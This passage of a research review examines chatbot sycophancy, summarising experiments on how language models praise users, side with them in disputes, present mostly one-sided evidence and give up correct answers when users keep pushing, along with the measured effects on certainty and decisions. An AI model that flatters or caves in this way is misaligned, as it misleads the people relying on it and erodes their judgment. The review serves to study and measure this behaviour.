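The third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the unprompted chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable conditions in two, so that some chatbots in each supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. For example, one sycophantic chatbot might give a supporter of gun control statistics in favour of it, while the other might only call the view thoughtful and well put.

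People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided presentation of facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

The Princeton model would predict this result, since praise gives its Bayesian agent no new example to learn from. The result also counts against a rival explanation, in which users treat the chatbot as a well-informed adviser and grow surer simply because it agrees with them. If that were right, agreement should have made users surer even without any facts.

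The evidence is less decisive than it sounds, because a significant difference in one pair of groups and none in the other doesn't establish that the two differences are unequal. The researchers would have to compare the differences directly to show that. If the experiment's five groups (the four chatbots plus a control) were about the same size, each had around 237 people. A simple comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects in this research are small, so praise could have a modest influence that the experiment didn't detect.

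The comparison is also between two selective sets of facts, one chosen to support a view and the other to oppose it. Someone whose opinion softens after hearing only the other side's best facts hasn't necessarily come closer to the truth, as with hand-picked counterexamples in the number task. A chatbot equivalent to the Princeton study's random triples would draw facts from both sides without regard to what the user thinks.

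Still, if facts and praise have separate effects, watching for flattery is poor protection. A chatbot that stopped flattering users would be less enjoyable to talk to, but it could keep presenting only one side of the evidence.

### Which chatbots people thought were biased

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which made it hard for them to correct for the sycophancy. They seem to have trusted selected evidence much as the Princeton model assumes.

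Participants were suspicious of the disagreeable chatbot, but it still moved their opinions almost as far as the sycophantic one did. Many of Enke's participants had similar trouble correcting for a slant they knew about.

The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Praise is the more natural explanation, because selective evidence about healthcare contains no information about whether the user is empathetic. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial might even take "what an insightful point" as evidence of their own intelligence.

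### How often chatbots take the user's side

Advice about personal conflicts gives models more room to simply approve of what the user did. In a *Science* study published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models (which anyone can download) from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

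The best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans" when responding to requests for everyday advice. The 49% is a difference in percentage points. Human replies affirmed the user 39% of the time, so the models' average rate was about 88%, more than twice the human rate. The familiar wording makes the gap sound smaller, because a relative increase of 49% would put the models' rate at only about 58%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and a neighbouring chart does the same for a set of posts where the human rate is zero, which makes sense only for percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, also gives the gaps as percentage points, from 38 to 55 depending on the model.

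Cheng and colleagues calculated the endorsement rate only from replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action or explicitly declined to. For everyday advice, the median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 questions. So a typical model endorsed the user in nearly nine out of ten of those replies, but in only about a quarter of all its replies.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster is zero. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. For statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier, the rate was 47%, again counting only replies that took a position.

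### Being in the right and making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum readers' verdict against them. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others.

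| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 (up 62%) | −1.34 (down 28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (up 43%) | −1.04 (down 21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (up 25%) | −0.49 (down 10%) |

The effects are much smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, particularly on willingness to repair. People in a real quarrel already know the other party and have a view of what happened, so one conversation is less likely to sway them. Their willingness to repair still fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale (95% CI −0.75 to −0.22), which is a lot for eight exchanges with a machine.

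These figures compare approval with disapproval. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the non-sycophantic replies in the imagined disputes came from a model told to be critical but polite. There was no neutral group, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain.

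Doubt is not always an improvement, either. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already judged the user to be at fault, so participants who felt they were in the right were mistaken by that standard. But nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants were presumably in the right. A chatbot that disapproved of them may have persuaded them to apologize when they had done nothing wrong.

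The experiments are relevant to ordinary chatbots because the sycophantic model in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do without special instructions, and the imagined disputes were ones in which GPT-4o had taken the user's side. They show what can happen when an ordinary chatbot approves of what someone did, but they don't measure the average effect of asking one for advice, since it will sometimes disapprove.

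A warm, human-like style affected people's judgements no more than a machine-like one, and presenting the same reply as human or AI didn't change its effect either. The content of the replies may matter more. Sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and leaving out the other side of a quarrel is selective evidence in the Princeton sense. But while Rathje and colleagues varied facts separately from approval, Cheng and colleagues did not do the same with the other side's perspective, so its omission is only a plausible mechanism.

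People were also more affected when they thought the adviser was objective. Many described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest", much as Rathje's participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased.

### Default chatbots compared with flattering ones

Two studies from late 2026 compared a default chatbot with a flattering one and a more critical one. Hall and Hart published one of them in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and Lee (2026) describes it in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem on their mind and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its default state.

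People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

This agrees with the Princeton finding that a default chatbot and a confirming one had similar effects. It also raises the same difficulty, because a study with about 146 people per group can easily miss differences smaller than a third of a standard deviation. Hall and Hart measured signs of mental effort, not certainty, and Lee points out that they did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Their result makes it more likely that people use something like the validating chatbot in everyday life, at least when they ask about relationships, but it doesn't show that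 the default chatbot left them with false beliefs.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured confidence. The researchers created four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, the "soft" version was supportive but could raise concerns gently, and the "hard" version had to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline version had no such instructions. Automated tests confirmed that the four versions behaved differently. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline, 45% for the soft version and 9% for the hard version.

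Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans talk with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions (p = .298). People changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, depending on the version.

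This appears to contradict Rathje and colleagues, who found that flattery raised certainty. But Naveed and Fain's study is too small to settle the matter. It had about 50 people per version, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.56 standard deviations. The 4-point rise that Rathje and colleagues found would be about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, a difference this study could easily have missed. Every participant also discussed the proposals with some version of the chatbot, so we can't tell whether the general rise in confidence came from the chatbot or just from talking the subject through.

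Averages may also hide a difference in how often people began to doubt. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. After adjustment, the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective version, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14, and the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction (p = .056). This fits the Princeton pattern, in which the main harm of an agreeable chatbot was that people did not come to doubt their beliefs.

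The results for the two flattering versions fit it less well. Confidence fell in 7.0% of discussions with the soft version and 9.7% with the hard one, both higher than the baseline. Perhaps some people noticed that the hard version would agree with anything and trusted it less, as Chandra and colleagues' aware users do when flattery is frequent. But with about 150 discussions per version, the difference between the hard version and the baseline is only about nine discussions, so it may be due to chance.

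The subject of the conversation probably explains some of the disagreement between studies of ordinary chatbots. Rathje's unprompted GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were in a discussion of gun control, whereas Hall and Hart's default chatbot resembled a flattering one in conversations about relationships. Similarly, in Naveed and Fain's automated tests, even the versions told to be sycophantic agreed with users least often on political statements. Batista and Griffiths wondered whether training to avoid offence might make chatbots more agreeable about politics, but the evidence so far leans against this.

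### Whether people prefer to be agreed with

People liked agreeable chatbots better in all four studies. Rathje's participants consistently chose them over disagreeable ones. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. It scored 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline.

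Most of these experiments, however, compare approval with criticism, so the results could reflect a dislike of being challenged more than a taste for flattery. When Naveed and Fain compared extra flattery with the baseline, they found no significant gain in respect, satisfaction or trust. A company might gain few users by making its chatbot more sycophantic than it already is, but could well lose some by making it more critical.

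The benefit to users is also uncertain. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two emails, asked the chatbot for feedback and revised them. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Hall and Hart's participants also wrote more when challenged, but given the email results, their longer answers may not reflect better thinking. However, the emails were simple complaints, and criticism might have helped more with a harder task.

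People may mind the manner of disagreement more than its content. The instructions in these experiments usually changed both at once, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery increased moral trust, or belief in the adviser's integrity, less when the replies were warm than when they were machine-like. This hints that manner matters, but the result was only just significant and didn't extend to quality ratings or willingness to return. Leung and Urminsky's participants rated broader search results as no less useful than narrow ones, which suggests that people will accept evidence against their view when nobody is telling them they are wrong.

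## An experiment on decisions in which a sycophantic chatbot narrowed differences

Conlon and Schwardmann studied what people chose, usually with small amounts of real money at stake, whereas the experiments on politics and quarrels recorded what people believed or said they would do. In their data, a chatbot that clearly favoured the user's side brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. This contrasts with the worry that agreeable advice pushes people further the way they already lean, for which they cite the Princeton paper and Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

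### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. Sessions typically took an hour. The tasks included dividing $2 between today and next week, estimating a tax bill, deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger and saying what they would pay for two bags of coffee. In 24 of the thirty tasks, the choice could affect someone's payment, because the researchers picked one task per participant at random and carried out the decision. Conlon and Schwardmann took the whole set from an earlier study by Enke and three colleagues, so they couldn't select tasks likely to give a striking result.

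Participants read the problem, answered two questions to show they had understood it, and clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. In a third of the tasks they then decided straight away. In the others they first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. Everyone made three or four decisions under each of three conditions, in random order, with no chatbot, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

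The baseline chatbot had instructions to hold a friendly conversation and keep its replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic version had an extra one-sentence instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, and participants didn't know which version they had. The chatbot's only information about a task came from the participant's messages, beginning with a ready-made one that described the problem and which way the participant was leaning.

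### One participant's savings decision

Participant 131 had to split $1,000 between a savings account paying a guaranteed 2% and a stock fund that had historically returned about 5% a year but could lose money. If this task counted toward payment, the researchers would wait a year and then pay out the final value divided by 350, so the real stake was about $3.

The participant leaned towards savings. The baseline chatbot replied that this made sense for someone who would find short-term losses stressful, and asked how they would feel if the fund dropped 15%. When the participant said it would bother them, the chatbot suggested putting a small part in the fund anyway, perhaps an 80/20 split. The participant liked that much better, and the chatbot praised the value of peace of mind. The participant asked whether the fund could turn out to be the safer choice. The chatbot said this was unlikely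 over one year, but added that the fund had a good chance of earning more. The participant put $200 into it.

The researchers counted three considerations the chatbot raised in favour of savings and one in favour of the fund, and it scored 8 out of 9 for agreement. But its only concrete suggestion was to put a fifth of the money into shares, which may be more or less than a nervous saver would have risked alone. A single conversation can't show which, so the group without a chatbot is an important comparison.

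### Slanted advice and smaller differences

To measure the slant, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations, each favouring one side of a task, and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. Human assistants who checked 160 conversations agreed with the model on 79% of the items and with each other on 73%.

Of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Users who keep defending a view may prompt the chatbot to give arguments for it, so the researchers also examined its replies to the standard opening messages alone. In those replies, the baseline chatbot was still 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's stated leaning.

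Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards the higher option in a task chose 1.03 standard deviations higher, on average, than people who leaned towards the lower one. After talking to the baseline chatbot, the first group chose 0.11 lower and the second 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, it shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The 95% interval for that change, about −0.10 to +0.04, also rules out a large average increase in the gap.

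The 0.22 probably overstates the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who leans towards cooperating has no more cooperative option to switch to, so any advice that changes their mind narrows the gap, whether or not they had a good reason to change it. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about the better option in those three tasks instead of their choices, the convergence fell to 0.14, which is still well above zero.

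The estimates pointed to convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and 10 of them were at least marginally significant. Only the task about the price of coffee showed marginal evidence of divergence (p = .054), and one such result among 30 could easily be chance. A wording mistake on the buttons for a carbon-offset task made people's leanings hard to interpret, but the convergence is slightly larger without that task.

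In an earlier version, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote that AI advice "depolarizes" choices. The October version refers to convergence, a safer word because agreeing more closely about savings or coffee is quite different from political depolarisation.

A newer experiment, Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), also paid people according to their choices and included a group without advice. The other participants talked to a chatbot or another person before deciding on a donation. They judged the chatbot more sycophantic than the human adviser, and also more trustworthy and convincing, yet average donations did not differ between the groups. This result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because in their data the two sides moved towards each other by almost the same amount, so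 the average choice hardly changed. Average donations could likewise stay the same while generous and less generous people moved closer together.

### What the experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers through mailing lists in experimental economics, decision research and human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic. Most (82%) predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and senior researchers were about as likely to predict this as junior ones. Only 10% expected convergence at least as large as the experiment found.

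Most of the experts who predicted convergence seem to have done so for a different reason. Nearly three quarters of them also expected more flattery to produce more convergence, perhaps because they thought users would see through it and reconsider. In the experiment, more flattery led to less convergence. Only 2.4% of all the experts predicted both that the baseline chatbot would bring choices together and that extra sycophancy would work against this.

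The survey described sycophancy before asking for predictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have made respondents think more about the danger. The experts were also wrong more about the direction of the effect than its size. The 110 who went on to make predictions for individual tasks forecast an average divergence of 0.08 standard deviations, whereas the comparable result was a convergence of about 0.13.

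### What happened to certainty

The Princeton argument is mainly about unjustified certainty, and people can become more certain without changing their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann measured certainty in two ways. They asked participants how sure they were that their final choice was close to the best one for them, and how sure they were that the right choice lay on a particular side of a fixed threshold, such as giving away more than half of the $3. They used the second answer to calculate whether people who leaned opposite ways had each become more confident in their own direction.

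All effects in the table are in standard deviations, relative to deciding without a chatbot. Where there are two figures, one is adjusted for differences between people and tasks and the other is not.

| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence in a direction | −0.05 to −0.07 | +0.12 |
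| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 to +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.19 to +0.20 |
| Size of error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10 |

The baseline chatbot made people more certain of their final choices, but not of their initial leanings. Their answers also became more accurate on the seven tasks with a right answer, so at least some of the added certainty was justified. A chatbot can help with such problems by doing the calculation. In one task, for example, it could use the tax brackets to work out that the tax on a $50,000 income was $10,500. In the other 23 tasks, the right choice depended at least partly on the person's own preferences, so nobody can check whether the added certainty was justified.

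The results for the more sycophantic chatbot look much more like the Princeton pattern. People's choices were about the same as if they had talked to nobody, but they were surer of those choices and more confident in the direction they had started with, an effect that recording only choices would have missed. On tasks that depended on personal preference, they gained significantly more certainty than with the baseline chatbot. Their accuracy improved less than with the baseline chatbot, and after the adjustments the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots wasn't significant.

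### Why slanted advice might still bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the chatbot and discount the flattery they expect, as in their formula. On this explanation, the more sycophantic chatbot undid the convergence because it flattered people more than they were used to.

The conversations give this some support. The two sides ended closer together when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, in tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They ended further apart when a greater share of its arguments supported the user. One passage in the October version instead links less convergence to a greater share of *opposing* arguments, evidently by mistake, since the accompanying table and the introduction both show the reverse. These patterns are only correlations. A person with a firm view may both draw more supporting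 arguments from a chatbot and make a more extreme choice.

The researchers also found that the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among everyone else (p = .02). They suggest that experienced users know how much flattery to expect. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should also have narrowed the gap more among frequent users, by a similar margin, because they would be discounting more of its flattery too. But it narrowed the gap by 0.03 in both groups. Perhaps frequent users give AI advice more weight, which would matter with the baseline chatbot but hardly at all with one whose advice pulled people neither together nor apart. Frequent users did rate the conversations as considerably more useful than others did. The estimates are too rough to decide between these explanations.

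Nobody asked the participants how much flattery they expected, so the central part of the explanation remains untested. An experiment under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could help. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo ask people how much of the sycophancy they recognise. They also vary how flattering the chatbot's tone is separately from how far it shifts its answers towards the user's beliefs.

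Conlon and Schwardmann considered several other explanations and found little evidence for them:

- If opposing arguments had more force because users hadn't already thought of them, each one should have moved choices more than a supporting argument did. It didn't, and if anything the supporting arguments mattered more.
- If flattery made criticism easier to accept, opposing arguments should have worked better alongside more supporting ones. They worked equally well with few or many.
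- If the baseline chatbot had seemed critical only beside the flattering one, convergence should have appeared only after people had met both. But it was already there in the first five tasks, at 0.179 standard deviations, and was 0.236 in the last five. (The text twice gives the first figure as 1.79, which would be larger than the whole original gap. The table has 0.179.)
- If the chatbot had behaved better because its instructions mentioned a research study, removing that sentence should have made it more sycophantic. The share of supporting arguments in its first replies barely changed.

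They also doubt that people converged because the conversation gave them time to reflect, since those who chatted for longer did not converge more. This test is limited because everyone who used a chatbot spent between two and a half and four minutes with it, while people without one went straight to the decision. If reflection has most of its effect in the first two minutes, comparing three minutes with four would miss it. The more sycophantic chatbot also gave people about three minutes and produced no convergence, so reflection alone can't explain the result. But reflection could have brought people together in both chatbot groups, and the extra flattery could have pushed them apart again in the more sycophantic one. Adding a group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons would help to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of stopping to think.

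### Whether people wanted more flattery

Companies might make chatbots more flattering because customers like it, even if present chatbots do little harm to decisions. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. One of these requests took effect for 1% of participants.

People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, against an average of 65%, though the difference in requests was only marginally significant. All three differences are tiny, but they give a company no reason to add flattery. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had a bigger effect, raising usefulness ratings by 0.18 points and requests for the same chatbot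 by about 5 percentage points.

This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra flattery won no more approval than the baseline. People in other experiments preferred agreeable chatbots to critical ones, but the baseline chatbot here was already agreeable, and about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Users may want some validation, but not much more.

Participants could also say which tasks they would rather discuss with a chatbot. They were keener to do so for complex problems and those with a right answer, and less keen for moral ones. The baseline chatbot narrowed differences by the same 0.20 standard deviations whether or not people had asked for help with that task, so at least within this set of tasks, people weren't seeking advice mainly where it narrowed differences less. This may not hold for people who turn to a chatbot in daily life,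 such as after an argument.

### How the decisions differ from the number puzzle

The two experiments seem to disagree about ordinary chatbots, but they differ in almost every feature that could affect the answer.

| Feature | Princeton experiment | Decision experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One abstract puzzle | 30 decisions, including saving, giving and shopping |
| What the chatbot supplied | Number triples | Arguments, facts and calculations |
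| Who knew the facts of the task | The chatbot | The participant |
| Points against the user's view | None if every triple fitted the guess | 38% of considerations from the baseline chatbot |
| Comparison | Random triples | No chatbot |
| Right answer | Always | In 7 of 30 tasks |
| Users' assumed attitude | Unaware of the slant | Expecting some slant |
| Main measures | Finding the rule, change in confidence | Gap between opposite sides' choices |

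The comparison group accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Batista and Griffiths compared the default chatbot with unbiased evidence and found it much worse, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with no advice and found it somewhat better. Both can be true, because a biased adviser may still know things that the person doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann did not include a chatbot that presented both sides equally. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced convergence by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, lowering the share from 62% to 50% would add roughly 0.14, for a total of about 0.35. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that ordinary sycophancy reduces convergence in a way that a comparison with no advice can't reveal.

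Access to the facts may matter just as much. In the number puzzle, everything participants learned after 2-4-6 came from the chatbot, so its choice of triples determined what they could find out. In the decision experiment, participants had the full description of the problem on their screens, so the chatbot could emphasise one side but couldn't hide the interest rate or the odds of a lottery. Most real questions probably fall in between. Someone asking about a family quarrel knows more than the chatbot, while someone asking about a medical treatment usually knows less, which is closer to the situation of participants in the number puzzle.

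It also mattered that the chatbot replied in words, which can support a user's view and still include a reason to doubt it, unlike a triple that simply fits the guess "going up in twos". A reply about savings can support a cautious choice and mention in passing that shares tend to earn more, and the user reads this even if they only wanted support.

People's choices can converge without getting closer to the truth, however. Two people who can bear different amounts of risk ought to invest differently, so if a chatbot nudges both towards an 80/20 split, one or both may end up worse off. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". The gain in accuracy supports this for the seven tasks with a right answer, but nothing shows whether the movement in the remaining tasks was an improvement.

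### Topics closer to people's identity

Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on subjects tied to their identity, and they point to the experiments on political opinions and personal conflicts as signs of this. Few of their own tasks involved such subjects. The task closest to politics was about an imaginary bill that would raise every household's income by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, and the instructions described the bill as a joint effort by Democrats and Republicans.

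The eight tasks involving moral questions give a little more reason for caution. Conlon and Schwardmann report no significant difference between these and the other tasks, but the estimates for the moral tasks alone are imprecise. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. The more sycophantic chatbot widened it by 0.08, which is also compatible with no effect. But with that chatbot, people who had leaned towards the higher option, usually the more generous one, chose 0.14 standard deviations higher than similar people who had decided without a chatbot. This is one of many subgroup results and may be due to chance, but it fits most of the experts' expectation that the chatbot would push users further in the direction they already leaned.

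## Tests of the chatbots: how far they favour the user's view, why, and what reduces it

The baseline chatbot in the decision experiment gave more points for the user's side than against it, but it ran on only two models, both from OpenAI. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more points for the user's side than against it. The Princeton argument depends on this kind of slant, which most tests of chatbots don't measure.

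### Caving in, choosing evidence and giving praise

If someone tells a chatbot that coffee is good for them, the chatbot might mention only the benefits, praise them for looking after their health, or mention the effect on sleep and then take that back when they object. Researchers call all of these sycophancy, but only the first, leaving out the drawbacks, is the mechanism in the Princeton study. Taking back a true statement is an error that a fact-check could catch. The *Science* study, which compared 11 models with human advisers, measured a different behaviour, approval of what users had done.

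These behaviours don't always occur together. In its first replies, Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot flattered the user in 29 of the 30 tasks and criticised them in none. It agreed with the user in 26 tasks and gave more supporting than opposing points in 24. The share of supporting points was the best predictor of how far people's choices converged, followed by agreement and then flattery. A test that looks only for flattery could therefore miss the behaviour that affects people most.

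### What 102 models had in common

Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the baseline chatbot's instructions and two messages for each of the thirty decisions, one leaning each way. Another language model then counted the points in each first reply. Nearly three quarters of the models were less slanted than the baseline chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic version. So the convergence found in the experiment wasn't due to an unusually balanced chatbot. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference to the slant in the three models they tried.

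The scores probably understate how far the chatbots favour the user's view. The researchers counted the 27% of replies with no recognisable point for either side as evenly balanced, which pulls every model's average towards the middle. The instructions limited replies to about two sentences, which left little room for the other side. A longer answer might be more balanced, or might just contain more points supporting the user's view.

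The earliest models were somewhat less slanted than later ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend since 2024. The share of supporting points fell by 0.24 percentage points a year (p = .77). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.3 percentage points a year, so a rapid change in either direction is unlikely.

Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study that re-tested 50 well-known quirks of language models by repeating the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to go along with the user. Both results could be right, because a model can agree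 more readily without choosing its points more selectively. The newest models also hardly ever invented references, so reducing hallucination doesn't seem to reduce sycophancy.

### How easily chatbots give in

Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and sent each one to seven models 50 times in a row. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or four replies. The rates for the other four models were below 1.5%.

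GPT-3.5 did much worse when statements were repeated. It affirmed three of them the first time and 18 the fiftieth time, so a test with one question per conversation would have missed most of the problem. In some conversations it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

All seven models are old by now, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The rates also mix sycophancy with hallucination, because the researchers counted a reply that rejected the false statement as an affirmation if it introduced another significant falsehood.

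The researchers then pasted the false replies into new conversations with the same models. According to the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, four of the seven models corrected every error, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors. Starting a new conversation may therefore help, at least with plain factual errors. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages keep influencing its later ones.

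*SPINE* (2026) tests newer models under sustained pressure from the user. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, it counts only cases where a model first gave the correct position and then abandoned it. Every model did this more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates. Models held out better when the user wanted something unethical than when the user's question contained a false assumption.

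Chatbots also reject famous falsehoods more reliably than obscure ones. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, models including GPT-5 rejected all eleven myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, though the replies to believers were harder to read. In the Arizona test, obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations.

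### How far a reply moves towards the user

Chatbots can also shift their answers without giving in completely. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured these smaller shifts on 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers noticeably more anxious. For each claim, language models wrote 32 prompts from users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. The researchers screened out prompts that contained new evidence, since a chatbot ought to respond to that. Other language models then estimated the probability implied by each prompt, *v*, and by each reply, *c*. The researchers fitted

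log odds of *c* = α + β × log odds of *v*

where α allows for the model's usual view of the claim and β measures how far the reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. At zero, the user's opinion makes no difference to the reply, and at 100 the reply moves as far as the user does.

Suppose one user thinks a claim is 10% likely, another thinks it is 90% likely, and a model's reply to a neutral user would imply 50%. If the model has a score of 28, its replies to the first two users would imply 35% and 65%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The table gives scores for six leading models in August 2026, with the gaps calculated the same way.

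| Model | Score in conversation | Gap | Score on instructions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 15 | 34 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 17 | 65 | 61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 30 | 70 | 65 |

In "instructions" prompts, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. For example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The researchers kept only tasks in which a false assumption would matter. All 18 models tested favoured the user's view more on instructions than in conversation. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 used a corrected one.

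The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores, because changing the prompt writer or the judges rarely changed the order. In conversation, every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. That difference is larger than several of the scores in the table, so Claude Fable 5's score of 1 depends partly on which model wrote the prompts.

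The Pander Score also measures the Princeton mechanism only indirectly. It doesn't show whether a reply moved towards the user by presenting different facts or by presenting the same facts with a firmer conclusion. Claude Fable 5 scored close to zero in conversation, but its successor, Fable 5.1, still raised mostly supporting points in Conlon and Schwardmann's test. The messages in that test were about decisions, where a chatbot can favour one side without misstating any fact.

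### Raters who prefer agreement

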